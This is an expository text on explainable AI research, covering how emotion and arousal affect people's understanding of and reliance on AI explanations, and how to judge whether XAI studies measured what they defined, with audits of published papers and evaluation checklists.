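Researchers often describe a feeling by its valence, which is how pleasant it is, and its arousal, which is how activated the person is. Valence and arousal aren't enough to identify an emotion, because fear and anger are both unpleasant and high in arousal.

| Measure | What it records | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Assessment Manikin | People's ratings of their own valence and arousal, chosen from rows of pictures | How people judge their present state | Feelings they don't notice or won't admit |
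| Modified Differential Emotions Scale | Ratings of named emotions | Whether people report fear or anger | Which sentence caused the feeling |
| State-Trait Anxiety Inventory | Answers about anxiety now and in general | Whether someone was anxious to begin with | Other emotions |
| Heart-rate variability | Variation in the time between heartbeats | Changes in the body, without interrupting the person | Which emotion caused them, or whether movement or mental effort did |
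| Coding of facial expressions | Facial movements, or a program's estimate of emotion from video | When an expression changed | What the person felt |

Richter, Schütze and colleagues, in *Influence of prior and task-generated emotions on XAI explanation retention and understanding*, used all five in a 2025 study at Bielefeld University. A program called EmoNet estimated arousal from each frame of video, and the researchers looked for sudden peaks:

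z = (current arousal − recent average) / recent standard deviation

The researchers counted a reaction whenever z exceeded 2.5, using a moving window of half a second. If a person's arousal has averaged 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.04, a jump to 0.32 gives a z of 3 and counts as a reaction, but a jump to 0.28 gives a z of 2 and does not. Someone who looked frightened the whole time would produce no reactions unless their expression changed abruptly. Some participants commented aloud on the explanations, which also moves the face, so speech may have caused a few of the peaks.

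Different measures of emotion can give different results. Lammert's doctoral thesis, *Human Factors in XAI* (2025), describes an experiment that made some people anxious and others happy. The anxious group had a larger change in heart rate, but software that analysed video of participants' faces detected no such difference.

### Fear, happiness and understanding

The Bielefeld study had 49 participants, 43 of whom provided complete data. They answered questions about themselves, including their gender, health and political orientation. They then spent five minutes reliving an event that had made them afraid (20 people) or happy (23 people) before choosing how much risk to take in a lottery. A virtual robot called Flobi used their answers to estimate how willing they were to take risks, recommended a choice, and explained how each answer had affected the estimate. For example, it told some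 participants that they were presumably less willing to take risks because their politics leaned left. Participants could then change their choice.

The researchers measured retention by asking participants to name the factors they remembered, and understanding by asking whether each factor had indicated higher or lower risk.

The attempt to induce emotions only partly worked. The fear group reported more arousal than the happy group (typically 2 out of 5, compared with 1), but rated their feelings as no less pleasant. The experiment therefore compared more and less aroused people and can't reveal much about fear as opposed to happiness.

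The induced emotion made no significant difference to retention or understanding. An earlier study of 24 participants, *Influence of prior and task generated emotions on XAI explanation retention* (Richter, Schütze and colleagues, 2025), had found weak evidence of an effect on understanding (p = 0.07, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if emotion had no effect). In the later study, with 43 participants, the evidence was weaker (p = 0.17).

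Reactions during the explanation seemed to matter more. Between about 30% and almost 60% of participants had at least one peak in arousal, depending on the factor Flobi was explaining. More peaks were associated with lower understanding. With each extra peak, the estimated odds of a correct answer fell by about 27%, which would reduce a 70% chance to about 63%. This doesn't show that arousal impaired understanding, because a confusing explanation could have caused both the peak and the wrong answer.

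The study also accidentally tested a false explanation, because a programming error made Flobi misreport to most participants how their attitude towards the future had counted. Later, 80% of the fear group (about 16 of 20 people) gave the answer that matched Flobi's mistake, compared with 57% of the happy group (about 13 of 23). This difference could easily be due to chance. The measure was also flawed because answers counted as understanding if they matched what Flobi had said, so people who believed the mistake scored better than people who remembered their own answers.

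When participants commented that an explanation was wrong, whether or not it was, the fear group understood significantly less than the happy group (p = 0.04). Richter and colleagues suggest that the surprise pushed people who were already aroused past the point where they could take in information. This is plausible, but the study included many tests, and one result just below the usual threshold of 0.05 is weak evidence.

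### Arousal, anger and advice

Emotion may also affect how people respond to an explanation. Lammert describes another lottery experiment that split participants into a more aroused half and a calmer half. The more aroused participants relied more on the AI's recommendation when the AI gave its three main reasons, or warned them that emotions might be influencing their choice, than when it gave no explanation. The calmer participants relied more on the recommendation when the AI gave no explanation than when it gave the three reasons. Valence had no consistent effect.

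Dividing participants into low- and high-arousal groups can hide a U-shaped relationship between arousal and behaviour. Paderborn University's *Between excitement and composure* (2026) reports an experiment in which 73 people imagined situations to put themselves into different emotional states. One group then worked on a solvable task and the other on an unsolvable one. The researchers measured heart rates and asked participants how they felt. People with low or high arousal were more likely to follow the AI's recommendations than people with moderate arousal.

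A researcher can test for a curve like this by adding a squared term to the analysis:

Advice taking = b₀ + b₁ × arousal + b₂ × arousal²

If b₂ is positive, the curve bends upwards at both ends. Suppose people with low, moderate and high arousal follow 60%, 40% and 60% of recommendations. Without the squared term, the analysis would fit a flat line, and arousal would appear to make no difference.

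The researchers think that moderately aroused people examine recommendations more critically, but these people may have rejected good recommendations as well as bad ones. An unsolvable task could also make people doubt their own ability and follow advice for that reason rather than because of arousal. The sample is small for locating a curve, because dividing 73 people among three levels of arousal leaves about 24 at each.

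Anger is the emotion most relevant to a refused applicant. In *Can AI Regulate Your Emotions?* (2025), Lammert made all the participants in an online experiment angry and then gave them an AI's recommendation for the lottery. The recommendation came with the AI's three main reasons, a warning about the influence of emotions, or no explanation. Half of the participants had also received a "nudge" at the start, an instruction to stay neutral and approach the task analytically. Participants relied more on the AI when it gave either kind of explanation. Reliance was also higher with the nudge, and appeared to be highest with both the nudge and an explanation.

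Because every participant was angry, the experiment can't show whether explanations affect angry people differently from calm ones. Accounts of the nudge's effect also conflict. Lammert concludes in a thesis that it can significantly increase people's willingness to follow AI recommendations, but Schütze and colleagues, who have worked with Lammert, say the same experiment found an effect on emotion and no significant effect on decisions.

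*Emotional Tides in the Sea of Automation*, a study of an automated aid for screening X-ray images, found no significant relationship between emotions and either trust in the aid or reliance on it. The study tried to induce happiness, interest, anger, sadness and fear, and reports that it succeeded with some of them. People's general tendency to trust strongly predicted their initial trust. The study concerned reliance on the aid rather than responses to explanations, so it doesn't directly contradict the lottery experiments, but it is a reason not to assume that a person's mood will change how they use AI.

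None of the lottery results show whether emotion makes reliance more appropriate. The right amount of risk depends on the person, so the researchers couldn't sort the recommendations into right and wrong ones. A trial with loan officers could test the effect of emotion by inducing different levels of arousal and counting how often each group followed the model's mistakes.

### Explanations that express emotion

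*The Impact of Explanation Design on User Perception in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2025) compared neutral explanations with soothing ones. Each of the 270 participants was shown a self-driving car in one situation, either following another vehicle, changing lanes or braking in an emergency. They watched three short videos of that situation in random order: one with only the car's status or decision, one with a "rational" explanation of what it was doing and why, and one with an "affective" explanation that added reassurance to the same information. They rated each version from 1 to 5 on five scales.

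| Rating | Rational compared with none | Affective compared with none | Affective compared with rational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 0.25 lower | 0.34 lower | No significant difference |
| Positive emotional experience | 0.19 higher | 0.37 higher | 0.18 higher |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | No significant effect of style | No significant effect of style | No significant effect of style |
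| Intention to use | No significant effect of style | No significant effect of style | No significant effect of style |

Jin and colleagues also report that trust was higher with either kind of explanation than with none. In their abstract, they describe affective explanations as outperforming the other styles "across multiple dimensions", but the only advantage they establish over rational explanations is that people felt slightly better.

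Satisfaction didn't depend on style, which is odd because it means people were about as satisfied with the explanation when they hadn't received one. The scale may have measured their opinion of the car's driving instead. The analysis also treated the 810 sets of ratings as if they came from 810 people, although each participant supplied three. This makes the differences between driving situations, such as higher satisfaction in emergency braking, look more certain than they are.

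For a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *The impact of expressing emotion within explainable AI in human-agent teamwork*, Wang (2024) had 62 people in two groups play a five-minute rescue game with a robot. The robot gave both groups the same explanations, such as that it was moving to area 3 because that was the closest unexplored area. For one group, it also expressed a feeling, such as "I am excited!" or "I am concerned!"

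| Measure | With emotion | Without emotion | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeability (1 to 5) | 4.27 | 3.52 | below 0.01 |
| Human-likeness (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 2.63 | below 0.01 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.93 | 3.65 | 0.15 |
| Messages the participant sent | 15.1 | 12.1 | 0.02 |
| Team performance | 70.7 | 57.3 | 0.09 |

The emotional robot was more likeable and seemed more human, but it did not significantly increase trust or performance. Once Wang took likeability and liveliness into account, people who saw the robot as more human trusted it less. One participant saw the robot as a tool and thought tools should not have emotions.

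Wang argues that emotion improved performance indirectly, by encouraging people to send more messages. This seems consistent with the data, since each extra message was associated with about 4.2 more points of performance, and three extra messages would account for nearly all of the gap between the groups. But the robot asked participants for instructions whenever it found a victim, so teams that performed well by finding more victims may have sent more messages as a result.

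### Systems and people that take emotion into account

An explainer can also respond to emotion without expressing any. Schütze and colleagues propose a model with three stages: arousal, understanding and agreement. A virtual robot explains the factors behind its recommendation one at a time while software monitors the user's face and heart. If the software detects a sudden change, the robot asks whether the user sees a problem and, if necessary, repeats the point, rephrases it or draws a contrast. Once the user understands, the robot asks whether they agree that the factor should count. A user who objects to the use of gender, for instance, could see what the system would recommend without it.

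The model requires only that users have enough information for a good decision, even if they disagree, so it is more than a method of calming people down. But if the software detects no arousal, the robot moves on to the next factor without checking whether the user has understood. A calm applicant who has misread the bank's explanation would get no help. The system could also interrupt too often. If each factor provokes a peak in 30% to 60% of people, as in the Bielefeld study, an explanation of ten factors would lead to three to six extra conversations with the average user. Schütze and colleagues have yet to test the model with users.

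Human explainers also consider feelings, and Collins, Chandra and colleagues (2025), in *Empathy in Explanation*, tried to capture how. They recruited 125 people to play a doctor explaining a fatal disease to a patient, and discarded the answers of 25 who failed a quiz about its causes. The possible causes were a virus and heavy drinking in youth. Participants chose which of the true causes to mention to patients who were either at peace with their past choices or inclined to regret them. In simplified form, the model scores each possible explanation like this:

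Value = a × (how well it accounts for the illness) + b × (how accurate it leaves the patient's beliefs about the causes) − c × (expected regret)

The expected regret depends on how likely the patient would have been to fall ill without drinking. In the model, either cause alone gives a 25% chance of illness, and both together give 50%. A patient who learns that both causes were present therefore learns that avoiding alcohol would have halved the risk. A doctor who gives c a high weight might mention only the virus.

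About half the participants said they had considered the patient's temperament. These "tactful" participants mentioned both causes 56.6% of the time, compared with 84.3% for the "candid" ones. The full model accounted for about 84% of the variation in the tactful group's responses. Removing the regret term reduced this to 58% but made no difference for the candid group. The effect was weaker when Collins and colleagues repeated the experiment with 120 people and replaced alcohol with milk, which patients have less reason to regret drinking.

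The fitted value of b, the weight on accurate beliefs, was 2.75 for tactful participants and 6.66 for candid ones, so the tactful group was more willing to leave a patient with a false impression. In this story, the omission did little practical harm because the patient had only days to live and had stopped drinking long ago. Our applicant can still change what they do, so if the bank left out missed payments to spare their feelings, they might miss another one before reapplying. Tact can also fail to spare the patient's feelings, since Collins and colleagues point out that a patient may notice the doctor avoiding the subject of alcohol and conclude that drinking was to blame.

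### Comfort, accuracy and manipulation

The argument for adapting explanations to emotion is that people who are too upset to take in a true explanation can't use it. The Bielefeld results give this some support. A bank could adapt its explanation without changing the facts, for example by putting the most important reason first or offering a phone call the next day.

The main worry is that reassurance will replace information, which would benefit a bank that wants applicants to accept its refusals. *Emotional Responses to Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a review of 154 contributions, found that research has concentrated on how emotional responses affect the use of AI and satisfaction with it, and has rarely discussed the ethics of making systems more human-like to produce those responses. Jin and colleagues also warn that users may find emotional language manipulative, patronising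 or insincere.

One reply is that designers can add warmth without removing facts, as Jin and colleagues did. That rules out deception by omission, but the tone can still mislead. Their emotional explanations lowered people's sense of risk without making the car safer, which is an improvement only if people had been too worried before. The rational explanations lowered it too, so the problem isn't limited to emotional language. When a robot claims to be concerned, that claim is also part of the explanation, and it is false if the robot has no feelings. "We know this is disappointing" is easier to defend in a letter from a bank because it describes the applicant's likely feelings, not the model's.

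Another reply is that ignoring emotion isn't neutral, because a cold letter also affects how people feel. This is true, but it is a better reason to test a letter's tone than to monitor people's faces and heartbeats. Lammert favours systems that respond to emotion but agrees that explanations should not encourage uncritical acceptance. Reassurance from a machine may also be less effective than its designers hope. In *Managing Anger*, Li and Shih (2026) describe an "AI label effect", in which AI help with controlling emotions works less well when people know it comes from AI.

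The bank could find out whether comfort costs accuracy by testing three letters on volunteers, with 100 people reading each. All of them would play an applicant whose 12 years in the job appear in the bank's records as zero. The results might look like this:

| Letter | Average distress (1 to 5) | People who noticed the false record |
|---|---|---|
| Lists the main reasons and the values the bank used | 3.8 | 60 |
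| Gives the same information after a sympathetic opening | 3.2 | 61 |
| Has the sympathetic opening but leaves out years in job | 2.6 | 8 |

Given these results, the bank should add the sympathetic opening, which reduces distress and does not appear to stop people from noticing the mistake. Leaving out years in job reduces distress further, but only because most people no longer know that anything is wrong. A fourth letter, with the omission but no sympathetic opening, would show how much the omission alone reduces distress. *Trust repair in human-agent teams* uses a similar design to separate the effects of information and feeling on trust. After a robot fails to detect an enemy, its apology can include an explanation, an expression of regret or both.

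## Judging whether a study measured what it defined

Researchers can define explainability sensibly, measure something else carefully, and present the result as if they had measured what they defined. Readers can usually notice this by comparing the definition with the results.

### A procedure for reading a claim

1. Find the sentence that says what the authors mean by "explainable", and note who or what has to meet it. If there is no such sentence, use whatever the abstract promises.
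2. Find the addressee, the purpose and the thing explained. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) traces much confusion in the field to uncertainty about the last of these. An explanation can concern the model's prediction, the real outcome that the model tries to predict, or a part inside the model. The reason a model refused an applicant may not be a reason to think that the applicant would have failed to repay.
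3. List every measure in the results, and write beside each one who or what supplied the data. For people, note how many took part, how the researchers recruited them and what they already knew. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that most studies report too little about participants' expertise for anyone to compare their results accurately, and that most rely on participants' own ratings of their knowledge.
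4. For each measure, ask whether it could come out well even if the system failed to meet the definition. If it easily could, it doesn't support the claim by itself. When the definition mentions understanding, check what people had to understand. In a talk that Stumpf and colleagues summarise, Timo Speith separates understanding the explanation, the output and the model.
5. Compare the participants with the addressee.
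6. Write the strongest conclusion that the remaining measures allow, and compare it with the one in the abstract.

### An invented loan paper

Suppose a paper defines explainability as "the degree to which refused applicants understand why the model refused them". The researchers train a small decision tree to imitate a bank's black-box lending model, and use the tree to explain each refusal. They report that the tree has a fidelity of 93%, and that 30 students who read the explanations rated their trust in the model at 5.6 out of 7 on average. They conclude that their method "makes automated lending explainable to applicants".

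| Measure | Source of the data | What it bears on | Could it be high if no applicant understood? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of 93% | 1,000 past applications | Whether the tree gives the same answers as the model | Yes, because no applicant was involved |
| Trust rating of 5.6 out of 7 | 30 students | The students' attitude to the model | Yes, because people can trust a model they misunderstand |

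Neither score directly measures explainability as the study defined it. The fidelity score is still useful, because if the tree disagrees with the model, an applicant who understands the tree has not understood the refusal. But a tree that approved everyone would score 90% at this bank, so the researchers should have reported fidelity for refusals separately. The trust rating is not evidence of explainability in this sense, and without a comparison group it doesn't show that the explanations affected trust.

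The study measured students' trust, but it needed to measure refused applicants' understanding. Correcting only the measure or only the choice of participants would not be enough. The results show only that a small tree reproduces 93% of the model's decisions and that 30 students said they trusted the model after reading explanations drawn from the tree.

#### A study that would have supported the claim

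The researchers could have recruited people whom the bank had recently refused, and randomly given half of them its ordinary refusal letter and the other half the same letter with the explanation added. Each person would see four altered versions of their own application, none mentioned in the letter, and pick the one the black box would approve. The researchers would find the right answer by running the black box itself, because if they used the tree, people could score well by learning a rule the bank doesn't follow.

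Someone who guesses has a 25% chance of being right. Suppose the researchers decide beforehand that the explanation is worth having if it raises the share of correct answers from 25% to 50%. The number of people they need in each group is roughly:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, and 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold.

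n = 7.84 × (0.1875 + 0.25) / 0.0625 ≈ 55

The study therefore needs about 110 people. With 30 people, 15 in each group, it could reliably detect only a much larger effect, such as a rise from 25% to about 70%.

A good result would show that the explanations helped these applicants predict the model's decisions on applications like their own. The researchers could add an open question about why the model refused them, since the definition requires reasons and a person might predict well without being able to state any.

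### Audits of published research

For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) spent three months with a professional librarian refining a search of Scopus, a large database of research papers. They found 18,254 papers with terms such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract. Only 253 of these also contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback". Three people scored each of the 253 and found that 16 were off topic, 109 had no human evaluation and 128 had one. Those 128 papers are 0.7% of the 18,254.

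The standard for counting as a human evaluation was low enough that the invented loan paper would have met it. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't give the number of participants, and some had only two or three experts. In many, participants did little more than say whether they thought the system was explainable, or they compared the new explanation with one that was obviously worse.

Moshkovitz and colleagues examined 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed to do. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method as their main contribution, 56% claimed to test faithfulness, 11% claimed to include a user study and 11% claimed to give a formal mathematical definition of explainability or interpretability.

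The last figure counts only mathematical definitions, so the other 89% may still have had definitions of another kind. The invented loan paper's definition would not count because it is in words, although a researcher could test it.

*Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* reviewed only papers that tested people. Of the 73 papers, 19 used an evaluation framework shared with another study in the sample, but studies that shared a framework often used different questions. Four studies used the nine-item satisfaction scale that Hoffman and colleagues published in 2018, but none used it in its original form. Two used eight of the items, one used five, and the fourth didn't report which items it used. In 33 of the 77 studies described in the papers, the participants were lay people who were not the system's intended users.

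These 73 papers were probably better designed than most, because the review excluded studies with only one participant or no comparison between conditions. Trust was the most common outcome, measured in 46 of the 77 studies, followed by understanding of the system in 31. But "trust" and "understandable" were among the review's search terms, so these counts may exaggerate how often researchers measure either one.

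### Why the audits disagree

Suh and colleagues cite three earlier counts, which also vary. Tim Miller and colleagues found that none of 23 workshop papers in 2017 included tests with people. Wells and Bednarz found that 17 of 25 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, had no user testing. Nauta and colleagues reported that about one in five papers evaluated explanations with users.

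| Audit | Papers | How the auditors identified tests with people | Share with such a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | 23 from one workshop | Brief survey of the papers | 0% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 from Scopus | Keywords in titles and abstracts, then reading the 253 matches | 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 from machine-learning conferences | A language model's answers about every paper | 11% |
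| Nauta and colleagues | About 300 from AI conferences | Systematic review | About 20% |
| Wells and Bednarz | 25 on reinforcement learning | Systematic review | 32% |

The keyword filter probably accounts for much of the gap between 0.7% and the higher figures. A paper passed only if its title or abstract had a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "evaluation", "trial" or "interview". The list didn't include "study", so an abstract that said "we conducted a user study with 200 participants" would fail unless it also contained one of the listed phrases. Nobody checked the 18,001 papers that the filter excluded. Suppose 110 of 1,000 papers tested people, but only 10 of those 110 used a listed phrase in the abstract. The filter would put the rate at 1% instead of 11%.

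A review of one field suggests that the filter missed many user studies. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, searched five databases with broader terms and read the full texts of promising papers. They found 82 suitable user studies in healthcare alone, nearly two-thirds as many as Suh and colleagues found across all fields. They also set aside 967 papers on other subjects that had passed a first screening for user studies. Some of those would have failed a closer reading, but it is unlikely that nearly all would have.

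Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would raise the rate to only 7%. This is a fair defence of their general point, but 0.7% is best read as a minimum. Their denominator also includes any paper with a matching phrase, whether or not it claims that people will understand something. Not all of the 253 papers they call "claims about humans" fit that description, since some used human feedback only to train a model.

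Moshkovitz and colleagues checked only 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88%), so the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. Errors matter most for uncommon features. If the language model wrongly answered "yes" for 12% of papers without a user study, it would report a rate of 12% even if no paper had one. The actual error rate for this question is probably lower, because it is easier to tell whether a paper claims a user study than, say, whether it is mainly about theory. The reported rate was also steady, between 9% and 11% at each of the six conferences examined.

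The rate also depends on which conferences are included. The same method gave 19% for papers at CVPR, a computer vision conference, and 20% at ACL, a language technology conference. Moshkovitz and colleagues left out human-computer interaction conferences, where they say user studies are more common, so their 11% describes machine-learning research rather than the whole field.

### What researchers and practitioners do

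Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 43 people with experience of explaining models. They excluded nine who had used only interpretable-by-design models and asked each of the remaining 34 about a recent project. About 70% of the 34 worked in universities, so the results are weaker evidence about industry.

Twenty of the 34 respondents wanted their explanations to increase trust, but only four ran any user study. To check whether the explanations were correct, 15 compared them with expert knowledge and 12 used a quantitative metric (respondents could give more than one answer). Eight didn't check at all, five of them because the explanations matched their expectations. An explanation that exposed an unexpected fault in the model would look wrong if judged by whether it matched expectations.

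When asked why they had picked a method, 18 respondents said that it was easy to use or well documented, and 10 said that rigorous research supported it. Fifteen said they hadn't known how to check an explanation's quality. Even so, 26 said that the explanations had helped them significantly or moderately. They may be right, since a doubtful explanation can still help a developer find a real bug. But people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer the survey.

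### Whether every claim needs a test with people

Suh and colleagues call testing with people "the gold standard for explainability claims". They compare an explanation to a signal, and argue that nobody can know an explanation has worked without checking that someone received and understood it. They also point out that a drug company can't skip clinical trials just because it believes in the biology. They answer the objection that participants are biased or unrepresentative by saying that researchers already test accuracy on datasets with the same faults.

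They apply this even to models that experts helped to design, because those experts can greatly overestimate how well they understand them. The apartment-price experiments also support testing models that people can read, since seeing the eight-input formula made people worse at predicting the model's output.

Other researchers reply that much of the work on explaining models isn't meant for end users. Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Explain to Question not to Justify*, divide the field into "BLUE XAI", which serves people such as patients and doctors, and "RED XAI", which researchers and developers use to question a model and find its faults. They argue that criticism of BLUE XAI doesn't carry over to RED XAI, because the two have different objectives.

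Both audits make some allowance for this. Suh and colleagues accept that broader testing is probably unnecessary when researchers use explanations for scientific discovery, or to learn how a system works, and present findings that specialists can check directly. They suppose such papers are a small minority. Moshkovitz and colleagues say their criticism is not mainly aimed at research that studies a model's internals primarily for scientific understanding. But 19% of the papers they examined were mainly about mechanistic interpretability, so such research may not be a small minority at machine-learning conferences. Their audit also included those papers in the total when it calculated that only 11% of papers had user studies.

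Whether a paper needs human participants depends on what it claims. A company that says a drug cures people has to test it on people, but a chemist who reports the structure of a molecule does not. A researcher who claims that part of a network detects negation can test this by altering that part and seeing what changes. Asking 30 students whether they find the claim convincing would add no evidence. If the researcher also claims that the discovery helps developers fix the network, some developers have to try using it.

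Some claims about a model's internals are also implicitly claims about people. Moshkovitz and colleagues criticise papers that extract "human-understandable concepts" from a model without defining what a concept is. If a researcher labels part of a network "sarcasm", an experiment on the network can show what that part does, but the researcher needs to test with other people whether they would recognise it as sarcasm.

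Requiring a user study in every paper could also produce more studies like the one in the loan paper, because a small survey of students is the easiest way to comply. Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a compromise, in which researchers first test whether an automatic metric predicts how well people do a particular task. For example, the bank's researcher could give applicants explanations of different lengths and find that those with at most three conditions work best. Later researchers could then measure length instead of running a user study, provided the task was the same and the applicants were similar. They would still need to test people occasionally, because a method designed to produce short explanations could leave out what applicants need.

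### Reporting checklists and their use

Moshkovitz and colleagues end with a checklist of five things a paper should have: a precise definition, claims that an experiment could refute, tests of faithfulness that suit the stated objective, a concrete application, and evaluation with people in the intended setting. They acknowledge that perhaps no single paper meets all five. The loan paper would do fairly well on its definition, refutable claims and application, and its main fault would appear only in the evaluation with people.

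Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, propose a form for researchers to complete when they introduce a new metric. They drew on eleven surveys of the field, which showed, among other problems, that researchers often introduce metrics without saying which property the metrics are meant to measure. On the form, researchers would state that property and the level of evaluation in Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme, which is partly meant to stop them from drawing conclusions about people from purely technical metrics. They would also describe how an explanation method could score well without improving the property.

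Their example, a completed card for the deletion test, mistakenly presents a high score as the goal, although a low score is better in the original version of the test. The form has no field for whether higher or lower scores are better, and adding one would be a simple improvement. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) proposes a similar card for explanation methods, which describes the method and lists its results on relevant metrics. Its intended readers include end users and regulators.

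Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025) present a more detailed checklist for medicine in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*. Its 14 items begin with the purpose of the explanations. Clinicians rate explanations on four-point scales for relevance, coherence and actionability, and developers report properties such as correctness and consistency. Brankovic and colleagues call the list provisional and say that more general checklists for medical AI, such as TRIPOD+AI and CLAIM, don't fully address explainability. But none of the 14 items is a test of whether clinicians understood the explanation. Researchers who define explainability in terms of understanding could therefore complete the checklist without measuring understanding.

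At least two papers from 2026 report using CLIX-M. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), which concerns the diagnosis of rare diseases, says that it addresses 12 of the checklist's 14 items fully and the other two, causal validity and bias, partly. Naming the partly addressed items is helpful because it shows readers where the gaps are. In *Exploring the potential of XAI methods in generating clinically meaningful explanations*, Rotbei, Soler and colleagues (2026) predict dangerous blood sugar levels in emergency patients and say that their work meets the checklist's standards. One standard they cite is a "CLIX-M principle of simulatability", which is not among the 14 items. As evidence that they meet it, they show that a surrogate tree relied on the same inputs as their model, but this does not test whether a person can predict the model's output. They acknowledge that a study involving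 clinicians is still needed.

Both papers used the checklist to assess themselves, and neither shows that using it led to a better study. Older checklists for medical AI in general also have a mixed record. The review *Artificial intelligence for MRI stroke detection* found that none of the studies it covered reported following the MI-CLAIM checklist, although 17 appeared in the years after the checklist's release in 2020. In *A systematic review of artificial intelligence in radiotherapy associated cardiovascular toxicity*, 34 imaging studies met 71% of CLAIM's requirements on average, but only six described how they approached explainability.

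Such omissions aren't always faults. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* found that 15 of 20 studies never mentioned explainability, and a study that makes no claim about explanations doesn't need to evaluate them. The two studies that showed explanations to clinical users are more relevant, because neither assessed whether users understood them.

A checklist for judging studies can also leave the meaning of explainability unclear. In *Deep learning in rib fracture imaging*, raters applied a ten-item checklist called MAIC-10 to 25 studies. Their average agreement was 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement on the "explainability" item was 0.19, the only item for which the review describes agreement as poor. The raters may have understood the word differently, in which case the item needs a definition before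 anyone can use it to judge a study.
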